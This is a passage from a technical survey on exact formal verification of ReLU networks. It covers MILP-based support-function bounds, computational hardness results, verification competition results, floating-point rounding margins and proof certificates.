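With several inputs, the remaining region is a box with a corner or slice cut off by a hyperplane. Relaxed clipping replaces this region with the smallest box that contains it, using a simple formula for each input. Complete clipping keeps the hyperplane as a constraint and recomputes the neuron bounds, again with a multiplier. For one hyperplane and n inputs, the best multiplier is among at most n + 1 candidate values, so sorting them solves the problem exactly. Clipping also works when the search splits neurons, because linear bounds turn a condition such as z ≥ 0 into a necessary linear condition on the inputs.

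Complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96%, but it did not always save time. On the nn4sys benchmarks, it needed about 20% fewer subproblems than relaxed clipping but took more than twice as long. It was faster on a very hard problem, proving the stability of a quadrotor's neural controller. Without clipping, the verifier had not finished after three days. With relaxed clipping, it took about 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems, and with complete clipping, about 22 hours and 1.1 billion.

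### Getting a maximum from a yes-or-no verifier

Most specialised verifiers check whether a network's single output is positive for all inputs in X, and do not return a maximum. To test whether r is a strict upper bound in direction d, we append a layer that computes r − d·f(x). If the verifier proves that this output is always positive, then ρ(d) < r. If it finds a counterexample x, then ρ(d) ≥ d·f(x) ≥ r.

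Bisection on r then narrows the interval [L, U] around ρ(d), as it does with a MILP solver that only checks feasibility. L starts at the value of d·f(x) for any input x, and U starts at the upper bound from bound propagation. A proof that r is an upper bound lowers U to r, and a counterexample x raises L to d·f(x), which may be well above r. If a call times out, L and U stay the same, and U is still a valid upper bound. However, the calls repeat much of the same work.

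Strong and colleagues avoid the repetition by changing the verifier. Their modified search continues past the first counterexample, where a verifier would normally stop. It treats each counterexample as the new incumbent, uses its value to discard other branches, and ends when no branch can improve on it. They applied this change to Marabou and compared the result, MarabouOpt, with bisection using the original Marabou and with MIPVerify, which solves the MILP directly.

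Each problem in the table is to compute a value of the support function. The taxiing networks take an image of 16 by 8 pixels and estimate an aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line, and the task was to maximise that estimate. The collision-avoidance networks, known as ACAS Xu, have five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, and the task was to maximise the difference between two outputs. Each solver had two hours of CPU time per problem.

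| Solver | Taxiing: solved of 180 | Taxiing: total time | ACAS Xu: solved of 180 | ACAS Xu: total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection with Marabou | 120 | 20,237 s | 82 | 107,422 s |
| MarabouOpt | 126 | 6,144 s | 97 | 61,864 s |
| MIPVerify | 180 | 3,150 s | 90 | 1,169 s |

The integrated search solved more problems than bisection in less time on both sets. MIPVerify solved every taxiing problem. On the collision-avoidance networks it was quick on the problems it solved, but MarabouOpt solved more. Each solver's times cover only the problems it solved, so the times are not directly comparable. When computing a template, it is worth trying a second solver on the directions where the first one times out. Each solver's upper bound is valid, so the enclosure can use the smaller one.

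### What carries over to the next direction

A template needs the same computation for every direction, but only the objective changes, so much of the work can be reused. A result can be reused if it depends only on the network and X, and not on a branch, an incumbent or the old direction.

Neuron bounds l and u that hold on all of X can be reused unchanged in the next direction, but bounds computed inside a branch are valid only within that branch. It is also unsafe to reuse bounds computed by discarding inputs whose objective value is below the incumbent, as clipping with an output threshold does, because a discarded input may be optimal in the next direction.

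The same distinction applies to cuts. The inequality 3h₁ ≤ x + 2h₂ + 1 holds for every input in the running example, so it is valid in every direction. In direction (3, −1), where the objective is 2h₁ − 6h₂, it lowers the root bound from 1.5 to the exact value 1. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves that adding a constraint that holds on the whole domain never invalidates an earlier decision to discard a subproblem. A cut that relies on the binaries fixed in one branch is not guaranteed to hold outside that branch.

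Incumbents from earlier directions make good starting points for a new one. Each is a real input with a known output, and the dot product of that output with the new direction gives its value there. For instance, the solution x = 1/2 from direction (1, 0) has the output (1/2, 1/2), which gives y₁ + y₂ = 1 in direction (1, 1). This is already the maximum, so the solver only has to prove that it is optimal.

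Upper bounds from earlier directions help with that proof. Once the solver has shown that y₁ ≤ 1/2, adding this inequality as a constraint lowers the root bound in direction (1, 1) from 3/2 to 4/3. The added limit must be a proven U, because an unproven incumbent value could exclude real outputs, and the error would then spread to every later direction.

The search tree may even be reusable. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) introduced IVAN, a tool for networks that change slightly after verification, for example when someone rounds the weights to save memory. IVAN keeps the tree from the original network, removes splits that barely improved the bounds, moves the effective ones to the top, and starts the new search from the leaves of the resulting tree. On average, this was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch for image classifiers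 and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu networks.

The same scheme can handle a change of direction, because d can be included in the last layer's weights, and moving to a nearby direction then changes those weights only slightly. Reusing the tree is always sound, since its leaves together still cover all of X. Ugare and colleagues tested changes to the network but not to the direction, so how much time this would save is unknown. When directions are far apart, the old splits may be poor choices, and it can be quicker to start a new tree for each direction and solve several in parallel, all using the same neuron bounds.

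## How hard the problem is and what sizes are practical

In the worst case, the number of subproblems that branch and bound visits grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. Other algorithms probably cannot avoid this on all networks, because computing even one value of the support function is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it, whose running time would grow at most like a fixed power of the input's length, would give polynomial-time algorithms for a huge class of scheduling, routing and logic problems. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of the hardest problems in that class.

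### A reduction from MaxCut

MaxCut is a classic NP-hard problem. Given a graph, the task is to divide its vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, describes a ReLU network with one hidden layer that encodes this problem. The network has one input xᵢ in [0, 1] for each vertex i and two hidden neurons for each edge. Its single output is the sum over all edges {i, j}

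g(x) = Σ [ ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) ].

At most one neuron of each pair is active, and their outputs sum to |xᵢ − xⱼ|. If every input is 0 or 1, the inputs divide the vertices into two groups, and an edge contributes 1 if it runs between the groups and 0 otherwise. The largest value of g at a corner of the box is therefore the size of the maximum cut, MaxCut(G).

No other point of the box gives a larger value. With all inputs except xᵢ fixed, each term |xᵢ − xⱼ| is a convex function of xᵢ, so their sum is too, and a convex function on an interval takes its largest value at an endpoint. We can therefore move xᵢ to 0 or 1 without lowering g. Doing this for each input takes any point to a corner where g is at least as large. Hence ρ(1) = MaxCut(G). Since the network has only two neurons per edge, a polynomial-time algorithm for the support function would also solve MaxCut in polynomial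 time.

For a graph with three vertices and all three edges, the output is

g(x) = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₁ − x₃|,

which is twice the difference between the largest and the smallest input. Its maximum is 2, for example at (1, 0, 0). This matches the graph, because separating one vertex from the other two cuts two edges.

The LP relaxation gives a loose upper bound on these networks. Every pre-activation z ranges from −1 to 1, so the relaxation allows the two neurons of an edge to add up to (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1, whatever the inputs are. Its optimum is therefore the number of edges, which is 3 in the example. For a complete graph on 100 vertices, the optimum is 4,950, almost twice the true maximum of 2,500.

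### Restrictions that help and restrictions that do not

The yes-or-no version of the problem is whether any input in X satisfies d·f(x) ≥ r. An activation pattern is enough to confirm a yes answer, because a single LP can check whether any such input has that pattern. The question is therefore in NP, and the MaxCut network shows that it is NP-complete, or among the hardest problems in NP. An upper bound requires a no answer, and nobody knows a similarly short proof that works in general for that case.

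Katz and colleagues proved in the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by encoding logical formulas as networks. In 2021 Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem remains NP-complete even for very simple networks, including those with a single hidden layer, so limiting the depth alone does not make it easy.

Limiting both the depth and the number of inputs does. In a network with n inputs and one hidden layer of N neurons, each neuron switches on or off along a hyperplane, and N hyperplanes divide the input space into at most

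C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N hyperplanes. For fixed n, this is a polynomial in N, so solving one LP per region takes polynomial time. Within each region, the neurons of a second layer are again affine functions of the input, so they divide it in the same way. The total stays polynomial as long as the number of layers is fixed too. With unlimited depth, this argument fails even for one input, as the folding network with 4ᴸ pieces shows.

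Soltanalian uses a similar method for networks with three inputs and one hidden layer of 32 neurons. The maximum over the box always occurs where three planes meet, each of them either a neuron's switching plane or a face of the box. The 32 switching planes and 6 faces give 8,436 triples to try. On 44 networks that he also solved as MILPs, the two answers agreed to within 10⁻¹⁴.

A polynomial-time method can still take far too long. With five inputs and 300 neurons in a single layer, the same method would have to try about 23 billion combinations of planes. The number of inputs appears in the exponent of the running time, which is probably unavoidable. *Parameterized hardness of zonotope containment and neural network verification*, by Froese and colleagues (2026), gives evidence that no algorithm can have a running time equal to a fixed power of the network's size multiplied by a factor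 that depends only on the number of inputs.

Some networks are easy for other reasons. If only ten neurons are unstable on X, solving at most 1,024 LPs is enough to solve the problem, however large the network is. If d·f(x) never decreases when an input increases, its maximum over a box is at the corner where all inputs are largest, so it can be computed by evaluating the network once.

### Random noise on the weights

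A hardness proof applies to worst-case networks, which might be rare. The simplex method for LPs, for example, can take exponentially many steps on specially constructed problems, but Spielman and Teng showed in 2004 that adding slight random noise to a problem's numbers makes the expected running time polynomial. If hard networks similarly depended on exact coincidences between their weights, noise would destroy those coincidences and make verification easy.

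Soltanalian's main theorem, from July 2026, rules this out as a general guarantee. He adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias, rounds the results to a fine grid and limits them to the range from −2 to 2. He assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can answer in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. This assumption is standard, though somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. Under it, no exact verifier has, for every original network, an expected running time polynomial in the size of the network, the length of its numbers and the inverse of the noise level.

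The proof starts from logical formulas with m clauses, where each clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold. For each formula, Soltanalian builds a network with four ReLUs per clause whose maximum over the unit box is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave unsatisfied. A theorem by Håstad implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas with u = 0 from formulas with u ≥ m/10. The corresponding maxima are m/3 and at most 0.3m, so the gap grows in proportion to m.

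The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but if the noise has standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, the probability that it closes the gap and changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on the noisy networks would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for the formulas, which contradicts the assumption.

The same gap shows that, without noise, the maximum is also hard to approximate well. Suppose a polynomial-time method always gave an upper bound at most 11% above the true maximum. For formulas with u ≥ m/10, its bound would be at most 0.333m, which is less than m/3, so the method would distinguish the two kinds of formula. An enclosure can use any upper bound, but unless P = NP, every polynomial-time method for computing upper bounds gives bounds more than 11% above the true maximum on some networks.

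The theorem does not imply that trained networks are usually hard, or that noise never helps a particular verifier. Soltanalian also leaves open whether polynomial-time algorithms exist for special cases, such as networks whose training gives them large margins. His paper is a single-author technical report, and he acknowledges making substantial use of language models to explore the proof and draft the text, so an independent check would be valuable. The expression (m − u)/3 did, though, match MILP solutions for 18 random formulas.

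### What current verifiers can solve

As Vidal and Ferry point out, an NP-hard problem can still be tractable in practice. The best recent evidence for ReLU networks comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition. Each question consists of a network, an input set and a condition on the outputs, and the verifier must prove the condition or find an input that violates it within a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the latest round, compares 13 tools on 3,373 questions in the main track. The tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost, most of which had one graphics processor.

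| Benchmark | Network | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 300 neurons in 6 layers | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Cersyve (safety of controllers) | 1,000–4,000 parameters | 2–6 | 90 s | 12 of 12 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 0.5–68 million parameters | 5 | 17 min | 20 of 21 |
| CORA (image classification) | 7 layers of 250 neurons | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
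| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 7-layer convolutional networks | not listed | 6 min | 38 of 60 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 questions, or 94%. Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, answered 3,108. PyRAT answered 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN also won the previous round. It answered 129 of the 200 CIFAR-100 questions that year and 160 in 2026, but its total on the CORA benchmark fell from 153 to 152. The questions in the two years may not be identical, so small differences mean little.

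The scores may also include incorrect proofs. In 2025, NNV had the highest score on CIFAR-100, with 190 claimed proofs for 200 questions. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the same 200 questions, so at least 19 of NNV's claims conflict with a counterexample. This may be because NNV has a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

No general MILP solver competed on its own, so the results do not directly show how one compares. But the leading tools use MILP as a component. α,β-CROWN computes tight neuron bounds and then uses a MILP solver on some smaller networks, and Vibecheck also combines MILP with faster methods.

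One benchmark uses the kind of network found in hardness proofs. It encodes 100 random logical formulas with up to 100 variables as networks with one hidden layer of up to 700 neurons. In 2025, three tools solved all 100 instances correctly. Specialised logic solvers also handle random formulas of this size easily, so the result does not contradict the theory, but it shows that individual networks from an NP-hard family can be easy.

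### What drives the running time

The number of parameters predicts running time poorly. The cGAN networks have up to 68 million parameters, but their five inputs vary only within small ranges. The number of unstable neurons matters more, because the search may have to consider both states of each one.

A tool called Relusplitter isolates this effect. It rewrites a network so that the function stays exactly the same but more neurons are unstable, and the same property becomes harder to verify. We can see how this is possible from an always-active neuron with 1 ≤ z ≤ 3, for which h = z. An equivalent expression is

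h = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which contains two unstable neurons. At z = 2 the true value of h is 2, but the LP relaxation now allows anything from 1.5 to 2.5. The output set and the support function are unchanged, so all the additional difficulty comes from the way the network represents the function.

The width of X strongly affects how many neurons are unstable. Let X be a box with centre c that extends by ε in each direction along every axis. A first-layer neuron with weights wⱼ and bias b is unstable exactly when

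|w·c + b| < ε Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

For a neuron with 100 weights of size 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.1 when ε = 0.01 and 1 when ε = 0.1. Widening the box therefore makes more first-layer neurons unstable and widens the ranges in later layers. In the running example, both neurons are unstable on [−1, 1], and only the first is unstable on [−1, 0.4]. Neither is unstable on [0.6, 0.8], so a single LP gives the exact maximum there.

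Results for image classifiers do not carry over to reachability problems because the input sets differ. In robustness questions, X usually contains only tiny changes to one image. The cersyve benchmark instead covers all states that a controller might encounter, and its networks have only a few thousand parameters.

Depth makes the problem harder even when the number of neurons stays the same, as Sosnin and Tsay showed by comparing shallow and deep controllers.

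How a network is trained also affects how hard the problem is. The proposer of the Challenging Certified Training benchmark ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that had been trained to make their robustness easier to prove. The test used 10,000 questions per classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. Overall, 5% of the questions timed out, but the share varied widely among the classifiers.

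| Images and largest change per pixel | Timeouts, normal network | Timeouts, wide network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.4% | 4.0% |

On CIFAR-10, there were fewer timeouts with the larger input sets, even though a wider X otherwise makes the problem harder. The two rows use different networks, and the developer trained each one for the amount of change used in its questions. Training for larger changes probably favours functions that are easier to bound but less accurate. Accuracy was about 57% for the 8/255 networks and 84% for the 2/255 networks.

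### Checking a threshold and finding the maximum

VNN-COMP queries are yes-or-no questions, which can be much easier to answer than computing ρ(d). In the running example, the root relaxation gives y₁ ≤ 0.75, and the true maximum is 0.5. The relaxation alone proves that y₁ never reaches 0.8, and the input x = 1/2 disproves the claim that y₁ stays below 0.4. Only thresholds above 0.5 and up to 0.75 require branching. Computing the maximum always involves the hardest thresholds in this range, because the solver must prove that no input gives a value even slightly above 0.5.

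SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, shows that many questions can be answered without branching. It searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries to prove the property with linear bounds. Ladner and colleagues report that it answered 1,551 questions, or 46% of the main track. On the CORA benchmark it answered 147, only five fewer than the best tools. On CIFAR-100 it proved no properties, because the benchmark's organisers had removed the questions that simple linear bounds could settle.

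Another benchmark nearly tests whether a tool can compute support-function values. Each of its 32 networks has two inputs between −2 and 2 and a single output, and the tool must decide whether the output can go above or below a given number. The proposer chooses this number at random, so it is usually not very close to the maximum or minimum. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that a tool can compute the exact range.

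Proving an exact maximum is clearly more demanding than answering a threshold question, as results on the ACAS Xu networks show. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 threshold questions about these networks with a limit of 116 seconds per question. When Strong and colleagues maximised the difference between two outputs of the networks in 2020, the best solver finished only 97 of 180 problems within two hours of CPU time per problem. The comparison is rough because the input sets differ and both software and hardware have improved.

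Published experiments give only a rough guide to the network sizes for which exact maximisation is practical. With few inputs and up to about a hundred neurons, a MILP solver often finishes within minutes, especially if the network is shallow or has tight neuron bounds. With several hundred neurons, whether the solver finishes in a practical time depends heavily on the network and on X. There are exceptions. For example, Sherlock easily solved a network with 6,845 neurons, while Tsay's solver ran out of time on one with 125.

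To decide whether d·y can reach r, a MILP solver does not need to compute ρ(d) exactly. It can stop as soon as its dual bound falls below r, which proves that no output reaches r, or as soon as its incumbent reaches r, which provides a counterexample. For a general enclosure, where no threshold is given, the solver can stop at a time limit and use its current dual bound to define the half-space.

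## Rounding errors and checkable certificates

The proof that the MILP's optimum equals ρ(d) assumes exact arithmetic. Solvers and deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits, so most operations introduce a small rounding error. The solver can therefore return a number below the MILP's true maximum, and the deployed network can produce an output slightly beyond a bound that is correct in exact arithmetic.

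### Solver tolerances and large constants

Because rounding makes exact comparisons unreliable, solvers accept solutions that violate the constraints slightly. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the solver by default accepts a violation of up to 10⁻⁶ in each constraint and accepts an integer variable's value if it is within 10⁻⁵ of an integer. These limits are absolute, so they don't scale with the numbers in the constraint.

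In exact arithmetic, loose limits only slow the solver, but with an integrality tolerance they can also make its answer wrong, because a big-M constraint multiplies the tolerance by M. Suppose an inactive neuron has the constraint h ≤ u·a with u = 1,000,000. The solver may accept a = 0.00001 as 0, and h can then be as large as 10, although the true output is 0. If both neurons in the running example have the limits −1,000,000 and 1,000,000, the solver may report y₁ = 10 at x = 0, where the network outputs 0. The true maximum is 0.5.

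Tight neuron bounds are the best remedy. With u = 1,000, the same neuron can output at most 0.01. With the exact bounds for the running example, the integrality tolerance raises the maximum of y₁ only to about 0.50001. A stricter tolerance also helps but, according to Gurobi's documentation, does not remove the effect entirely. Indicator constraints may also give more accurate solutions, but they are often slower.

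Accepting extra points makes the enclosure looser but still sound. However, the incumbent may not be a real output, which is worth checking by running the network on the solver's input x. If the solver stopped at an apparent counterexample that the network does not reproduce, the question is still open.

Errors that lower the dual bound are more dangerous. An LP solver ignores a possible improvement of less than 10⁻⁶ per unit of a variable. If that variable can move by a million units, the solver may ignore an improvement of up to 1. A solver can also wrongly declare a subproblem infeasible and discard real outputs with it. Gurobi's documentation demonstrates such a failure by multiplying the columns of an LP by random factors. This only changes the units of the variables, so the optimum should stay the same. With factors of up to 10⁷, the solver still finds the right value but warns of a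 constraint violation of 839,220. With factors of up to 10⁸, it reports that the model is infeasible or unbounded.

Such failures seem to be rare on well-behaved problems. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) rechecked the decisions of SCIP, an academic solver, in rational arithmetic and found the overwhelming majority correct. SCIP was less reliable on subproblems with no exact solution, where it sometimes found a slightly invalid one and used it to discard other subproblems. Solvers also contain ordinary bugs. *MIP-DD* (2024) counts 51 MILP-related bugs that SCIP's developers fixed in versions 8.0.1 to 8.1.1.

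A neuron bound that is even slightly too tight removes real inputs from the program. Code that computes l and u by interval arithmetic should use outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Bounds from an LP or MILP solver also need widening. If a solver reports u = −10⁻⁹ for a neuron, keeping the binary variable is safer than treating the neuron as always inactive.

### Rounding in the deployed network

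Even a perfect solver would analyse a slightly different function from the one that runs, because the running network rounds its results. In the common 32-bit format, each operation has a relative error of up to μ = 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The order of operations also matters. In this format, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. The same weights can give slightly different outputs on another processor if it orders the operations differently.

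An exact bound has no margin for rounding error. Some input attains ρ(d), and if rounding moves the computed output further in direction d at that input, it lies outside P.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests how rounding affects a formally verified certifier on three image classifiers. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant, a proved limit on how fast the outputs can change with the input. For each network, Murray found inputs that were certified as robust even though the 32-bit network classified a neighbouring input differently. These neighbours were about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ away. In 16-bit arithmetic, the distances grew to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. At the distances people normally certify, 0.141 to 0.3, Murray's search found no false certificate for any test image.

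Rounding usually has a tiny effect in naturally trained 32-bit networks, but this is not guaranteed. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) describes constructed networks on which floating-point verifiers give wrong answers.

A proved margin restores the guarantee. Consider a neuron with n weights whose inputs hⱼ may already be off by up to eⱼ. Barring overflow and underflow, its computed pre-activation differs from the exact one by at most

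Σⱼ |wⱼ|eⱼ + γ( |b| + Σⱼ |wⱼ|(|hⱼ| + eⱼ) ), with γ = (n + 1)μ / (1 − (n + 1)μ).

The first term carries earlier errors forward and the second adds the neuron's own rounding. ReLU adds no rounding and never enlarges an error, so we can apply the formula layer by layer, using the neuron bounds to limit |hⱼ|. If it gives a limit ηᵢ on the error of output i for every x in X, then the deployed network satisfies

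d·y ≤ ρ(d) + Σᵢ |dᵢ|ηᵢ.

For a neuron with 100 weights of size 0.1, no bias and exact inputs between 0 and 1, the rounding error is at most about 0.00006.

Murray proves a margin of this kind using matrix norms, along with conditions that rule out overflow, and has checked the proofs in the proof assistant Rocq. His certifier takes milliseconds per input on networks with layers of 128 to 1,024 neurons. It loses few certificates to the margin except on one network, which classifies small colour photographs, where measurements from a more precise run recover most of the loss. GPUPoly, an older verifier that accounts for rounding with a cruder margin, loses most of its 32-bit certificates on most of the image classifiers in his comparison.

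Software verifiers can also check the network's program code directly, including its floating-point operations, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that they do not scale well to large networks.

### The tolerance terms of Lomuscio and Maganti

In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti allow for rounding inside the MILP itself. They give each neuron a variable ε ≥ 0 and loosen two of its four constraints to

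h ≥ z − ε and h ≤ z + M(1 − a) + ε.

The solver minimises the sum of all the ε, which must not exceed a tolerance t. This tolerance is set to 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁴ for networks with binary inputs.

If the solver correctly finds no solution, the network cannot reach the forbidden outputs even when its neurons deviate by a total of up to t. We can do the same for a support function by keeping the limit on the total deviation and maximising d·y. In the running example, this raises the maximum of y₁ from 1/2 to 1/2 + t.

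The scheme does not guarantee that the deployed network's rounding errors add up to less than t. Lomuscio and Maganti based t on the precision of 32-bit numbers, not on the weights, and the rounding error in the 100-weight neuron described above could be 60 times t. Giving each ε its own limit, proved from the weights and neuron bounds, would provide the guarantee if the output layer were treated the same way. The ε terms also offer little protection against the solver's own errors. Gurobi accepts a violation as large as 10⁻⁶ in a single constraint, and it does not return to a subproblem that it has wrongly discarded.

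### Exact rational solving

A solver that computes with fractions avoids rounding. It can represent the network's stored weights exactly, because every floating-point weight is an integer times a power of two. The numerators and denominators can grow very long, though, so exact solvers do as much work as they safely can in floating point.

*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) compares SCIP's exact mode with its default floating-point mode on general MILPs. The exact mode solved 161 problems and the default mode solved 342. Floating-point SCIP solved 235 without the features that the exact mode does not yet support, so those features account for part of the difference. The exact mode is roughly ten times slower than the default, or three to four times slower when both use the same features. The exact mode also has to close the gap between incumbent and dual bound completely, which an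 enclosure does not require.

Exact arithmetic does not protect against programming errors. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) therefore extends exact SCIP to write out a certificate, a proof that a separate and much simpler program can check.

### A proof made of weighted sums

For an LP, the certificate is a list of nonnegative multipliers, one for each inequality. The root relaxation of the running example gives y₁ ≤ 3/4, and three of its inequalities prove this:

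- h₁ − x/2 ≤ 1/2, with multiplier 1
- x − h₂ ≤ 1/2, with multiplier 1/2
- −h₂ ≤ 0, with multiplier 3/2.

Multiplying and adding them gives h₁ − 2h₂ ≤ 3/4. The multipliers are the solution of the dual LP, which solvers compute anyway. In general, if the constraints are Av ≤ b and the objective is g·v, a checker has to confirm that the multipliers λ satisfy λ ≥ 0 and λᵀA = gᵀ, and that λᵀb is at most the claimed bound. In rational arithmetic this check has no rounding error, and it is valid however the solver found λ.

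Multipliers from a floating-point solver are usually slightly off, but the ranges of the variables can repair them. Suppose the second multiplier comes out as 0.4999. The weighted sum then gives

h₁ − 0.0001x − 1.9999h₂ ≤ 0.74995.

The right-hand side is below the LP's true maximum of 0.75, so it is not a valid bound on y₁ in the relaxation. The left-hand side falls short of h₁ − 2h₂ by 0.0001x − 0.0001h₂. Since x ≤ 1 and h₂ ≥ 0, this shortfall is at most 0.0001, which proves y₁ ≤ 0.75005. If x could reach a million, the shortfall could reach 100, which is another reason to keep all ranges tight.

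For a MILP, the certificate also has to cover the branching. Two cases prove the exact bound y₁ ≤ 1/2:

| Case | Inequalities | Multipliers | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ = 1 | h₁ − x ≤ 0, x − h₂ ≤ 1/2, −h₂ ≤ 0 | 1, 1, 1 | h₁ − 2h₂ ≤ 1/2 |
| a₁ = 0 | h₁ ≤ 0, −h₂ ≤ 0 | 1, 2 | h₁ − 2h₂ ≤ 0 |

Because a₁ must be 0 or 1, the bound holds for the whole network. The pattern a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1 is impossible because adding its constraints x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ −1/2 gives 0 ≤ −1/2. Multipliers that produce such a contradiction form a Farkas certificate.

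Besides weighted sums and case distinctions, VIPR, the certificate format of Cheung and colleagues, needs only one other kind of step. Some cuts require rounding down the right-hand side of an inequality whose coefficients and variables are all integers. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) points out that the check covers only the program written in the certificate file. For ReLU networks, that program contains the neuron bounds l and u, which may be wrong. With the faulty limit of 1/4 on z₂ from the running example, a valid certificate can still prove the false bound y₂ ≤ 3/4. The neuron bounds therefore need their own proofs, and someone has to check that the constraints match the network's weights.

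### Proofs for ReLU verifiers

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates to Marabou. Each proof is a tree that copies the verifier's search, with a Farkas certificate at each leaf.

Marabou may tighten thousands of bounds during one search, and storing a proof for each would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep one list of multipliers for each variable's current lower bound and another for its upper bound, and update each list whenever its bound improves. Some deductions from the ReLU are not weighted sums, so for these the proof records a rule from a fixed list and the multipliers for the bound that the rule was applied to.

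Isac and colleagues tested 45 ACAS Xu networks on four properties each. Marabou found that 113 of the 180 properties hold, and its proofs for these had over 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per property. The checker accepted 97 of the 113 proofs in full and rejected 77 leaves in the others. The solver cvc5, which uses more reliable arithmetic, confirmed each of those 77 cases in under 20 seconds, so the faults lay in the recorded proofs and not in Marabou's answers. Producing proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually much faster than the original search. However, Isac and colleagues had to switch off some of Marabou's bound tightening for these runs, and the proofs do not cover its preprocessing.

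This approach requires trusting a small checker instead of a large verifier, so the checker must be especially reliable. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker for Marabou's proofs. The checker has a formally verified core and uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic. Proof size is a harder problem, because the proof grows with the number of splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that even a small network's proof may need a lot of memory, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies how to shrink the proofs.

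*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) extends rational certificates to the steps before the search, including tightening bounds and deciding that a neuron is stable. Gokavarapu also proves that an infeasible system in n variables always has a certificate with at most n + 1 nonzero multipliers. For a network of the size that Xiang and colleagues analysed, with all 49 neurons unstable, the relaxation has 152 variables and 402 inequalities, so 153 multipliers are enough for any infeasible leaf. In a companion paper on incremental certificate learning, he combines certificates from different branches into one proof for the whole input set, but only outlines how to test the scheme on benchmarks. These certificates describe the network in exact arithmetic, so a bound for the deployed network still needs the rounding margin.

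For larger networks, *Certified but Private* (2026) certifies CROWN's looser bounds instead of the optimum of a MILP. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets the network's owner prove a bound without revealing the weights. For a four-layer network with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, CROWN computes the bounds in 0.44 seconds. Producing the 17-megabyte proof takes 226 seconds, and checking it takes about 10.

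## Choosing directions and assembling the enclosing polytope

Solving the MILP for a direction d gives one half-space, d·y ≤ ρ(d), or a slightly looser one if the solver stops early or the bound includes a rounding margin. The enclosure P is the intersection of these half-spaces. How tightly P fits depends on the directions, and each one requires its own MILP, so it is worth choosing them carefully.

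### From support values to a polytope

For the running example, six directions are enough to show what happens.

| Direction d | ρ(d) | Half-space | Where Y touches its boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/2 | y₁ ≤ 1/2 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | y₁ ≥ 0 | (0, 0) and (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | y₂ ≤ 1 | (0, 1) |
| (0, −1) | 0 | y₂ ≥ 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 | segment from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1) |
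| (1, −1) | 0 | y₁ ≤ y₂ | segment from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1/2) |

The four axis directions give a box of width 1/2 and height 1, with area 0.5. Direction (1, 1) cuts off its upper right corner, and direction (1, −1) cuts off its lower right corner. The two cuts each remove an area of 0.125 and leave the triangle conv(Y), with area 0.25.

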